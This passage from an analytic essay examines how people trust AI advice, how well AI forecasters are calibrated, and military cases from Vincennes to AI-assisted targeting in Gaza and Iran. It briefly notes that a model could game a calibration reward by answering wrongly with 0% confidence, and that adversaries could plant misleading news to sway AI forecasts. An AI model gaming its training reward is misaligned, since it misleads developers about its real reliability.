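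Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 126 more people. This time they told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, gave them the correct answer after each practice task, and summarised the AI's performance at the end of practice. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. People with the overconfident AI rejected more of its advice, both wrong and right, and the warning did not significantly improve their results overall.

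The reason seems to be that people treated a fault in the percentages as a fault in the answers. Among participants with the overconfident AI, the average trust rating for its predictions was 5.2 without the warning and 4.4 with it; among those with the underconfident AI, the ratings were 5.0 and 4.4. The second drop is particularly unhelpful, because learning that an AI is more accurate than its percentages suggest is a reason to follow it more. Participants who used the information well would have added ten points to the AI's percentages or subtracted ten from them, and otherwise carried on as before.

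That is hard to do in the middle of a task. If a staff knows that its adviser overstates its chances by ten points, it would probably do better to correct the figures before the commander sees them than to attach a warning. A warning may be all it can offer if it lacks the record needed to correct them. The photograph task was also low-stakes, and the participants had no special skill at it, so experienced officers might handle a warning better.

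### Learning from a cautious AI

An AI's stated probabilities can also affect how people judge later cases without the AI. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint dated 19 November, tested this on 300 novices, who estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images with immediate feedback, then practised with an AI that showed its own prediction after each judgment, and finally judged 120 new images with neither feedback nor AI. Better Brier scores in the final test raised their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

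All participants saw predictions from the same program, which was about 94% accurate, in one of three forms. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system. Another group saw a recalibrated version, in which most probabilities were close to 0 or 100%. The rest saw only "blast" or "non-blast". The caution in the original probabilities was a side effect of training. The developers had trained the program on probabilities given by human annotators, and it learned a human level of certainty along with the skill.

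Only the cautious version, which showed the original probabilities, improved people's own calibration. The measure was the reliability term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, where zero is perfect. This term fell from 0.063 to 0.041 for the group that saw the cautious version and barely changed for the other two groups. When participants in the first group said 90%, the real chance was about two-thirds before they saw the AI's probabilities and about three-quarters afterwards, so they were still overconfident, but less so.

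Novices should not have copied the well-calibrated version's confidence, because they were less skilled. They classified about 70% of the cells correctly, compared with the program's 94%, so they should usually have sounded much less sure. A novice who always claimed 94% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.268, which is worse than the 0.21 for always claiming 70%. The preprint also cites earlier work in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's average confidence, which made the overconfident majority worse calibrated.

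Most of the improvement probably came from participants lowering their confidence in every answer rather than learning which cells were hard to classify. The cautious group's classification accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but the other groups gained nearly as much. Like Friedman's short training for officials, this kind of general lesson in caution helps only people who start out overconfident.

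The experiment supports considering cautious AI estimates in training, but not distorting the estimates commanders use in operations, where an underconfident AI would lead them to reject good advice. The blood-cell study also shows that ordinary feedback can have little effect. All the novices were told the right answer after each of 100 judgments, yet nearly half of their answers in that phase were still 10% or lower, or 90% or higher.

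### How people can trust too much and too little

The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion in a single afternoon, although the two look like opposites. Suppose an AI and an officer disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 60 of them.

| How the officer responds to a disagreement | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Correct final answers |
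|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Follows 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice | 8 | 12 | 80 |

An officer who randomly follows the AI half the time makes both mistakes often. If he were urged to trust it more, he would reject less good advice but follow more bad advice. Only the officer in the last row makes few mistakes of either kind, because he can tell which advice is good. Kahn and colleagues likewise conclude that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce aversion, and that the two may need separate remedies.

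Task difficulty is one of several conditions that affect whether people follow or reject advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers about three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from time pressure. Difficulty and time pressure also occur together in war, where a staff with ten minutes to choose a route has a harder problem and less opportunity to check the machine's answer.

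Confidence in their own first answer makes people less likely to follow AI advice. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none. Keeping one's first answer is sensible when the confidence is justified, but an officer as overconfident as the officials in Friedman's survey would reject much sound advice even without disliking machines. Kahn and colleagues note that their measure of aversion cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

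The procedure may also make people seem more resistant to advice than they would be in practice. Participants commit to an answer before they see any advice, so following it means admitting a mistake. A commander who opens a planning tool and sees a ranked list has no first answer to defend, and might accept the top plan more readily. The aircraft experiments also can't show whether people fail to notice a danger because the machine gives no alert, a recognised form of automation bias, since every test of bias in them depended on advice that participants could accept or refuse.

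Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with systems that are consistently accurate than with systems whose accuracy varies. The more accurate system can still lead to better decisions overall. If a system is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and its users miss 80% of the errors, 4 errors get through. If another is wrong in 30 cases out of 100 and its users miss only 30% of the errors, 9 get through. The danger is greatest when conditions change and the first system starts to fail more often, because its users will have lost the habit of checking.

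Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more distrustful of a system after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser will sometimes favour an attack that fails, so users who abandon an adviser after one defeat will discard good advisers along with bad ones.

The Israeli results suggest that higher stakes tend to make people more cautious about machines. Other causes of aversion have more to do with how people understand the advice. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), a study of how consumers see AI explanations, reviews earlier experiments and reports that people prefer human judgment partly because they find it easier to understand how a person reached a recommendation. Patients resist medical AI when they think it ignores what is unique about them, and a commander could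 easily object in the same way to an AI adviser trained on other people's battles. Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecast a little makes them more willing to use it. A headquarters might let officers change the estimate of enemy strength and see how the win probability responds. This would also let them raise the win probability of a plan they already like, so the staff should keep a record of the original estimate.

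### What senior officers say they trust

The participants closest to real commanders were officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. In an October 2023 survey, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College asked them how much they would trust an AI-enabled military technology in a large war. Each officer rated nine scenarios on a five-point scale. Nine features of the scenarios varied at random, including the AI's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the number of civilian deaths and the kind of regulation.

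Officers trusted AI more when it was more precise. On a five-point scale that Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 for AI with moderate precision, 0.62 for substantial precision and 0.70 for maximum precision. Officers also trusted AI more for gathering intelligence (0.68) and for protection (0.66) than for strikes, and they trusted it more when international rules governed its use. Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer uncritically to machines.

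These officers, however, rated technologies rather than deciding whether to act on advice. People may ignore a system they say they trust, or follow one they doubt when they are short of time. The scenarios also told officers how the technology had performed, including how many civilians had died and how much it had contributed to the mission. It is reasonable for trust to depend on known results, but a commander has to choose a plan before its results are known.

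No experiment described here gave senior commanders a choice among plans with AI win probabilities attached. In the closest studies, cadets identified aircraft, military personnel judged strikes and civilians worked out where photographs were taken. Commanders choosing a plan usually have a staff to question the figure, and sometimes days to think about it, which could reduce their reliance on the machine. But they can't check a forecast against a guide as the cadets could, which could increase it. The plan with the highest figure is also the one most likely to be overrated.

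Researchers could test this by giving experienced officers several plans for the same simulated operation. Some officers would see calibrated probabilities, others would see figures inflated by ten or twenty percentage points, and the rest would see none. Each officer would record an estimate and a preferred plan before and after the advice, along with the lowest chance of success at which they would still go ahead. Researchers could then see whether inflated figures change which plan officers choose, or lead them to attack when the chance of success is below their own minimum.

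## Tests of how well AI systems are calibrated

To show some officers calibrated probabilities and others inflated ones, an experiment needs an adviser whose calibration has been measured. Since 2025, researchers have scored AI probabilities on thousands of questions with known answers, but hardly any of those questions resemble "Will this attack succeed?" The scores depend partly on how the researchers obtained the probabilities.

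### Where an AI's probability comes from

An image classifier gives a raw score to each category it covers and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The usual formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the raw score for category i. An object that scores 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for tractor appears on the screen as 94% tank. The shares add up to 100% even if the object is a bus and the program has no category for buses, so an unfamiliar object can get a high figure for a wrong label.

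A language model uses the same formula to choose the next token (a word or part of a word). In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe three ways to get a probability from a model: reading its token probabilities, asking it for a percentage, or asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree.

Analysts who use token probabilities typically multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so ten tokens at 95% each give about 60%. The product measures how likely the model is to write that exact sentence, so it is lower for long answers and for answers that the model could have phrased in several ways. Asking for a single word avoids most of this problem, but analysts can only tell whether an 80% probability of writing "yes" corresponds to an 80% chance of success by checking it against outcomes.

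A stated percentage is easier to read, and most forecasting tests use one. But the model produces it like any other text, so it may give the probability of something other than what the user asked about. This seems to have happened in Nel's *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people bet on events. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and the probability of "yes". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a figure above 50% for 299 of the questions, although only 40% of the events happened. Taken literally, its figures were on the right side of 50% about 41% of the time, but its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time. GPT-5.2 probably often stated its confidence in its own answer, so "no, 90%" was scored as a 90% chance of yes. Nel attributes its Brier score of 0.433 to severe overconfidence, but this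 mix-up may account for much of it. The gap between the accuracy of the figures and that of the yes-or-no answers was 14 to 19 percentage points for three Chinese models in the test, but only about 3 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

Evaluators can estimate a model's confidence without asking it for a percentage, by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. If 18 of 20 answers predict success, the estimate is 90%. But the answers all come from the same training, like the repeated crisis decisions in the wargame experiments, so a model that has learned a wrong load limit for a bridge may repeat it in all 20 answers.

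### What training does to confidence

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and less so afterwards. Newer training methods can have a similar effect. Many current models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with known solutions, and training makes whatever led to right answers more likely. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in this way and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 88% to more than 98%. Accuracy rose by less than confidence, and measured overconfidence grew from 0.31 to 0.36.

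This happens because a right answer gets the same reward whether the model is 60% or 99% confident, so the model gets the most reward by putting all its probability on one line of reasoning that works. It may then apply similar reasoning to an unfamiliar problem with the same confidence and be wrong.

Developers can also reward calibration, but a poorly designed reward is easy to exploit. If the reward were only the Brier penalty, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies which rewards prevent this, and finds that some of them still lead to overconfidence and others to underconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that if a model states nearly the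 same high confidence every time, there are few lower figures for the training to reward. Teaching the model to use a wider range of figures before this training improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

Ma and colleagues also show that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident, because the changes that make it more accurate tend to raise its confidence further. They therefore rewarded the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. On five sets of mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.128 for the model trained this way, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B, and its accuracy matched that of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training can therefore repair much of the damage it does to calibration. However, the method relies on problems with known answers, so a developer who wanted to train an adviser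 on win probabilities in the same way would need a large set of battles with known results.

### Scores on public questions

Claude Opus 4.5 did best in Nel's test, where every question closed after the models' training data ended. The table shows six of the ten groups into which Nel sorted Claude's forecasts.

| Average stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36 | 19% |
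| 25% | 42 | 33% |
| 44% | 36 | 33% |
| 57% | 34 | 35% |
| 75% | 24 | 54% |
| 95% | 20 | 70% |

Claude's probability estimates rose with the true frequencies but were too extreme at both ends. Its Brier score was 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.24 it would have received for always giving the base rate of 40%.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, found a little more skill in a larger test with 3,000 questions from Polymarket, another prediction market. On the more recent half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Newer versions did no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The models scored between 0.102 and 0.229 on the 34 recent questions about geopolitics, but that is too few questions to rank them.

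The models could not look anything up in either test. The strongest AI forecasters search the news, break a question into parts and combine several models, and they now compete with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, including ACLED, which records political violence around the world. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions. That was a quick change from the spring, when superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 on market questions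 and the best AI about 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

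The most important objection for military use is that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment complains that nobody has examined whether the leading systems do the same. A system that repeats market prices can score well, but it would not help a military staff, because there is no public market on operational questions such as the outcome of a river crossing the next day.

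The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems on the same questions. A negative score means the AI team did worse. Metaculus hides the human forecasts from the AI systems in its tournaments.

| Tournament | AI team's score | Professionals significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
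| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the AI team's probability for that outcome was typically about 18% lower than the professionals', and a score of −0.3 means it was almost the same. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which also reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time.

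On public questions that resolve within months, the best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people. Commanders rarely have access to either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that the general-purpose models used in chatbots are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

### Forecasts of armed conflict

AI systems have done worse on tests about war, partly because most of those tests used older or simpler systems. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) used 660 cases from 22 countries to test GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The models had to predict whether deaths in a conflict would exceed 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that get little English-language news coverage relative to their level of violence. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases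 from the most heavily covered countries and missed all five escalations that occurred. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries instead of forecasting escalation.

A simple statistical model given eleven facts about recent violence did better than either GPT-4o or Llama. But the two language models had received only the country's name and the dates, which gave them little basis for telling one month from another. Their overall results got worse when Nemkova added three months of event counts. This failure is more revealing, although they still had less information than the statistical model, which also had the recent numbers of deaths.

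In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested newer models on the war that began when Israel and the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026. They chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave five models the news published before each one, and asked 42 questions about what would happen next. The average gap between the stated probability and the outcome was 0.28. It was 0.21 on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise, and 0.33 on political signals and on the spread of the war to other countries.

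These figures do not show how well calibrated the models were, because an average gap rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who states 70% has an expected gap of 0.42, while one who states 100% has an expected gap of only 0.30. The researchers warn that assertive models can look better on this measure, and they don't present the study as a benchmark. The difference between topics is still informative, and it is bad news for military headquarters, which mostly need to know what an opponent will do.

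### Correcting the figures

Developers can often improve an AI's probabilities without retraining it. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which moves every figure towards or away from 50%. For a yes-or-no forecast it works like this:

1. Collect past forecasts with known outcomes that played no part in training.
2. Convert each probability to odds, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1.
3. Raise the odds to the power 1/T, where T is the "temperature". With T = 2, this is the square root, or 3 to 1.
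4. Convert back to a probability, here 75%.
5. Choose the T that gives the past forecasts the best score, and apply it to new ones.

No temperature can move a figure from one side of 50% to the other, so the method cannot fix an adviser that overrates every plan. Platt scaling can, because it also shifts the figures up or down:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and a and b are numbers that the analyst fits to past outcomes. The adviser described earlier gave promising operations a 95% chance of success, and 80% of them succeeded. It gave doubtful operations a 70% chance, and 40% of them succeeded. Fitting both groups gives a = −1.13 and b = 0.85.

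| Stated probability | Past success rate | After temperature scaling (T = 2) | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| 85% | No past cases | 70% | 59% |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Platt scaling fits this record perfectly because it has two adjustable numbers and only two groups to match. The record covers ten operations, so the fit could easily be luck. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never falls as the stated probability rises, but it needs even more outcomes.

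All these corrections assume that events given a particular probability will happen as often in future as they did in the past. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) shows that this assumption can easily fail in prediction markets, where the error in prices varies with the topic and the time left until the event. Prices for political events tend to be too close to 50%, so a correction that moves overconfident forecasts on other topics towards 50% would make the political prices less accurate.

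Recalibration also cannot supply knowledge that a forecaster lacks. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) compared Llama-3.3-70B's first forecasts on 310 conflict cases, 21% of which escalated, with its forecasts after each of five methods of making it reconsider. After Platt scaling, all six sets of forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.166. Always forecasting 21% would have given about the same score (0.21 × 0.79). The recalibrated probabilities were calibrated on average but had almost no resolution, meaning they barely distinguished the cases that escalated from those that did not. This was true even though one of the methods raised the share of escalations that the model's yes-or-no predictions caught from 39% to 68%.

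Ensembles combine forecasts from several systems, usually by taking the average or the median. The Brier score of an averaged forecast is never worse than the average of the members' scores. If two systems give 90% and 50% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier penalties average 0.53, while the penalty for their average forecast of 70% is 0.49. The gain depends on the members continuing to make different mistakes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* found that the correlation between models' errors rose from 0.42 on older events to 0.62 on recent ones. Adding weak members also makes an ensemble worse. Wilson reports that in the summer Metaculus tournament, the ten best AI systems together scored −0.26 against the professionals, but all 274 together scored −12.08.

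Conformal prediction replaces a single figure with a range that should contain the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose a staff has 19 past forecasts of how long a river crossing would take and wants ranges that are right at least 90% of the time. It lists the 19 errors from smallest to largest and takes the eighteenth, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that error is five hours, a forecast of 12 hours becomes a range of 7 to 17 hours. For a yes-or-no question, the method may return "success", "failure" or both, and "both" means that it couldn't rule out either answer at the chosen rate.

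The 90% guarantee holds however the errors are distributed, provided the next crossing is interchangeable with the earlier ones, as if all twenty were random draws from the same pool. The 90% is an average over many crossings, so the ranges could be right nearly always on quiet rivers and much less often under fire.

### Why a good public score may not carry over

All of these corrections rest on an assumption that fails when an enemy adapts. Other differences between a tournament and a headquarters also matter, including the subject of the forecasts. Tournament questions cover topics such as oil prices and elections, while a commander may need to know whether a battalion can hold a ridge. Alexander writes that the best human forecasters and AI systems, despite their excellent records, have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year. They might make the same mistake about a form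 of warfare that changes as quickly, such as the use of small drones.

Much of the information a military staff uses is secret. The leading public systems rely on searches of recent news, which a classified network may not allow, and nobody has published scores for the same systems working from patrol reports and intercepted messages. Their accuracy could fall without news searches, or rise if the secret information is better.

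An enemy has more reason to mislead a military headquarters than most people have to mislead a forecasting tournament. On the eve of the strikes on Iran, news reports described progress in talks between Washington and Tehran. According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave these reports considerable weight and rated it more likely that the United States would favour sanctions or diplomacy, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this much less likely. The paper calls the signals smokescreens, though it doesn't show that anyone planted them. Even if nobody did, the reports moved two of the models in the wrong direction, and an enemy could plant similar reports deliberately.

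Most public forecasting questions are about what will happen, but a military staff asks what will happen if it carries out a particular plan. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought AI had improved but was still behind the best people.

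Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a commander about causes. If armies usually attack across a ford when the far bank is lightly held, attacks at fords will have a good record, but choosing a ford will not reduce the number of defenders. The institute is studying the problem with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the result differs. Commanders cannot replay a war in this way, and a staff's own record grows too slowly to show what its decisions caused.

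Past battles are a poor way round the shortage because language models' training data includes accounts of them. This presence of a test's answers in the training data, called leakage, would let a model "predict" the outcome of Midway from memory. Research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* found that telling models to ignore what they know doesn't reliably work. Leakage can be hard to rule out even for recent events. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* treats questions resolved from 30 June 2025 as new to all four Claude models, but lists January 2026 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data. Some answers may therefore have been in that data, though Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than the other three models.

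### The staff as the alternative

Most of these difficulties affect officers too. An enemy can deceive them, their last war may not resemble the next one, and they rarely learn how accurate their estimates were. The officials in Friedman's survey had an average Brier score of 0.280 on quick judgments, worse than if they had answered 50% every time. That score and the AI scores come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much an AI adviser would help. But the officials' score does make unaided first impressions a low standard to beat. A commander who ignores a forecaster with a good record also has to rely on something else.

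The case for using AI forecasts is strongest for the parts of an estimate that resemble public forecasting questions, such as whether a neighbouring country will close its airspace next month or whether a government will accept a ceasefire. AI systems have a record on questions like these, but not on whether a company can take the far bank of a river by dawn. A staff could use a system that has scored well for the first kind of question and its own analysis for the second, and keep the two figures separate.

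When the staff and the AI both estimate the probability of the same event, averaging the two estimates is a reasonable start. If the staff's estimates would score 0.28 and the AI's 0.20, the averaged estimates would score 0.24 or better. The AI's estimates alone might score better still, but the staff cannot know that until it has scored both on its own operations.

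## Decision aids in operations and field trials

Armed forces have used computerised decision aids in combat for decades. The older ones tracked aircraft and missiles and did not judge plans, but official inquiries into their failures describe in detail how crews used the output under pressure. Newer systems nominate targets and draft courses of action, but much less information about them is public.

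### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks many aircraft at once and combines radar with other data on the crew's displays. Aegis also recorded what it displayed, so the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare that record with what the crew told the captain.

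| | Aegis recordings | Crew's reports to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly |
| Identification signal | Mode III code that the control tower had assigned | Mode II code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its air corridor | Off its route and moving to attack |

The mistake began when an operator's set briefly picked up the Mode II code, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airport that the airliner had just left. The set did not follow a moving target automatically, so it may still have been pointed at the airfield. The code never reappeared, but most of the team now believed that an F-14 was approaching.

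A petty officer then announced several times that the aircraft was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same reading in front of him and passed on the report without checking it. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had found reliable. The captain's large display could not show altitude in real time. He was also fighting Iranian gunboats and had less than a minute to make his final decision.

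Medical experts who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives data that do not fit. The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' description of the case as algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. It supplied an altitude and a code, which people had to interpret. There is also no sign that the adviser weighed the altitude and rejected it. He apparently never looked at it, so greater trust in the machine would have helped him only if it had made him read the console.

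The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the report of a rapid descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield, was not answering warnings, and could have attacked from its true altitude.

Standing instructions also influenced the crew's initial assumptions. The task force's guidance labelled all aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist ordered a correction. In an invented example, one in a hundred such aircraft is an attacker, and a report of a descent is eight times as likely for an attacker as for an airliner. By Bayes' rule, the report raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 7.5%. If the crew starts from even odds instead, the same report raises it to 89%, so a default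 label can matter more than a sensor reading.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US crews operating Patriot, a system that shoots down missiles, acted on classifications that were wrong. On 22 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the sequence:

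1. The Tornado began its descent towards the base, and its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
2. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because of a power failure that its crew could not see.
3. The display showed a missile coming directly at the battery.
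4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired.

Patriot's designers had based its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad. The British board of inquiry thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. Patriot crews also trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew that shot down the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

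This fits the definition of automation bias, but the crew had little other information. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of friendly aircraft. The board thought this picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. Telling them to be more sceptical would have helped little without more information or time.

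After twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had also lost some of the skills needed to keep track of all aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, examined Patriot's whole record in the war. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. It also fired on friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew. In the second incident, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot died after the system classified his jet as a ballistic missile.

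Two errors among some 41,000 coalition sorties is about one in 20,000. But two of the eleven engagements that the board describes, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, and this figure is more relevant to a crew looking at an alarm. The table shows how the share of false alarms depends on the misclassification rate, assuming that the system also detects all nine real missiles.

| Friendly sorties misclassified | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of all alarms that are false |
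|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

A crew can be right to fire even when most alarms are false. If letting a real missile through were ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, the threshold for firing would be a probability of 1/11, or about 9%, that the target is a missile. This threshold applies when the crew must decide at once. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had used more of the minute it had to decide.

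The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. This mismatch was a case of distribution shift. The Board recommended giving operators more control.

### Lavender in Gaza

In the war that began in October 2023, the Israeli military reportedly used software to score people, whereas Aegis and Patriot classified objects in the air. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, describes a program that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The number of targets depended on where officers set the cut-off. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) puts the total at 37,000 potential targets.

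The most serious allegations, in an extract published by Longreads (2024), came from Israeli intelligence officers whom Abraham did not name. Early in the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he would spend about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army allegedly knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

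If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, the system misidentified about 3,700 of them. The chance of error for any one person could be very different from the average. Suppose 20,000 people scored near the top and 4% of them were misidentified, while 17,000 scored just above the cut-off and 17% were. The overall error rate would still be about 10%, but the rate in the second group would be about four times that in the first. Lowering the cut-off would add more people like those in the second group.

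The reported check was also weak because confirming that a target is a man catches a mistake only when the person marked is a woman or a child. Spending ten minutes on the same check would find no more errors, but a quick look at a second source of intelligence might.

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. It says the software's output is advisory and that people make the key decisions (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). According to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a digest of news coverage, the military denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before each strike. However, it did not deny that Lavender exists.

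In December 2024 the Washington Post published an investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary, it described a procedure in which an intelligence analyst vets the software's recommendations and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". Citing the investigation, Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They interpret the use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels that commanders had decided to accept.

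If they are right, the main cause of wrongful strikes was a policy choice and not automation bias, because a commander who knowingly accepts a 10% chance of misidentification is not deferring to a machine. The two accounts are compatible, though, since a commander who has already accepted an error rate has less reason to demand a long review of each case. Records of how often analysts rejected recommendations, and at what scores, would show how much the review mattered, but none are public.

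Commanders also had to decide how many civilian deaths to accept in a strike. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the Post that the Israeli military appeared to have become willing to accept more during the war. Deaths could therefore have risen even if Lavender's accuracy had stayed the same.

### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence, helps staffs select targets and ran Anthropic's Claude. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Claude and Maven helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

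Kahn and colleagues report that, before the war, 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq.

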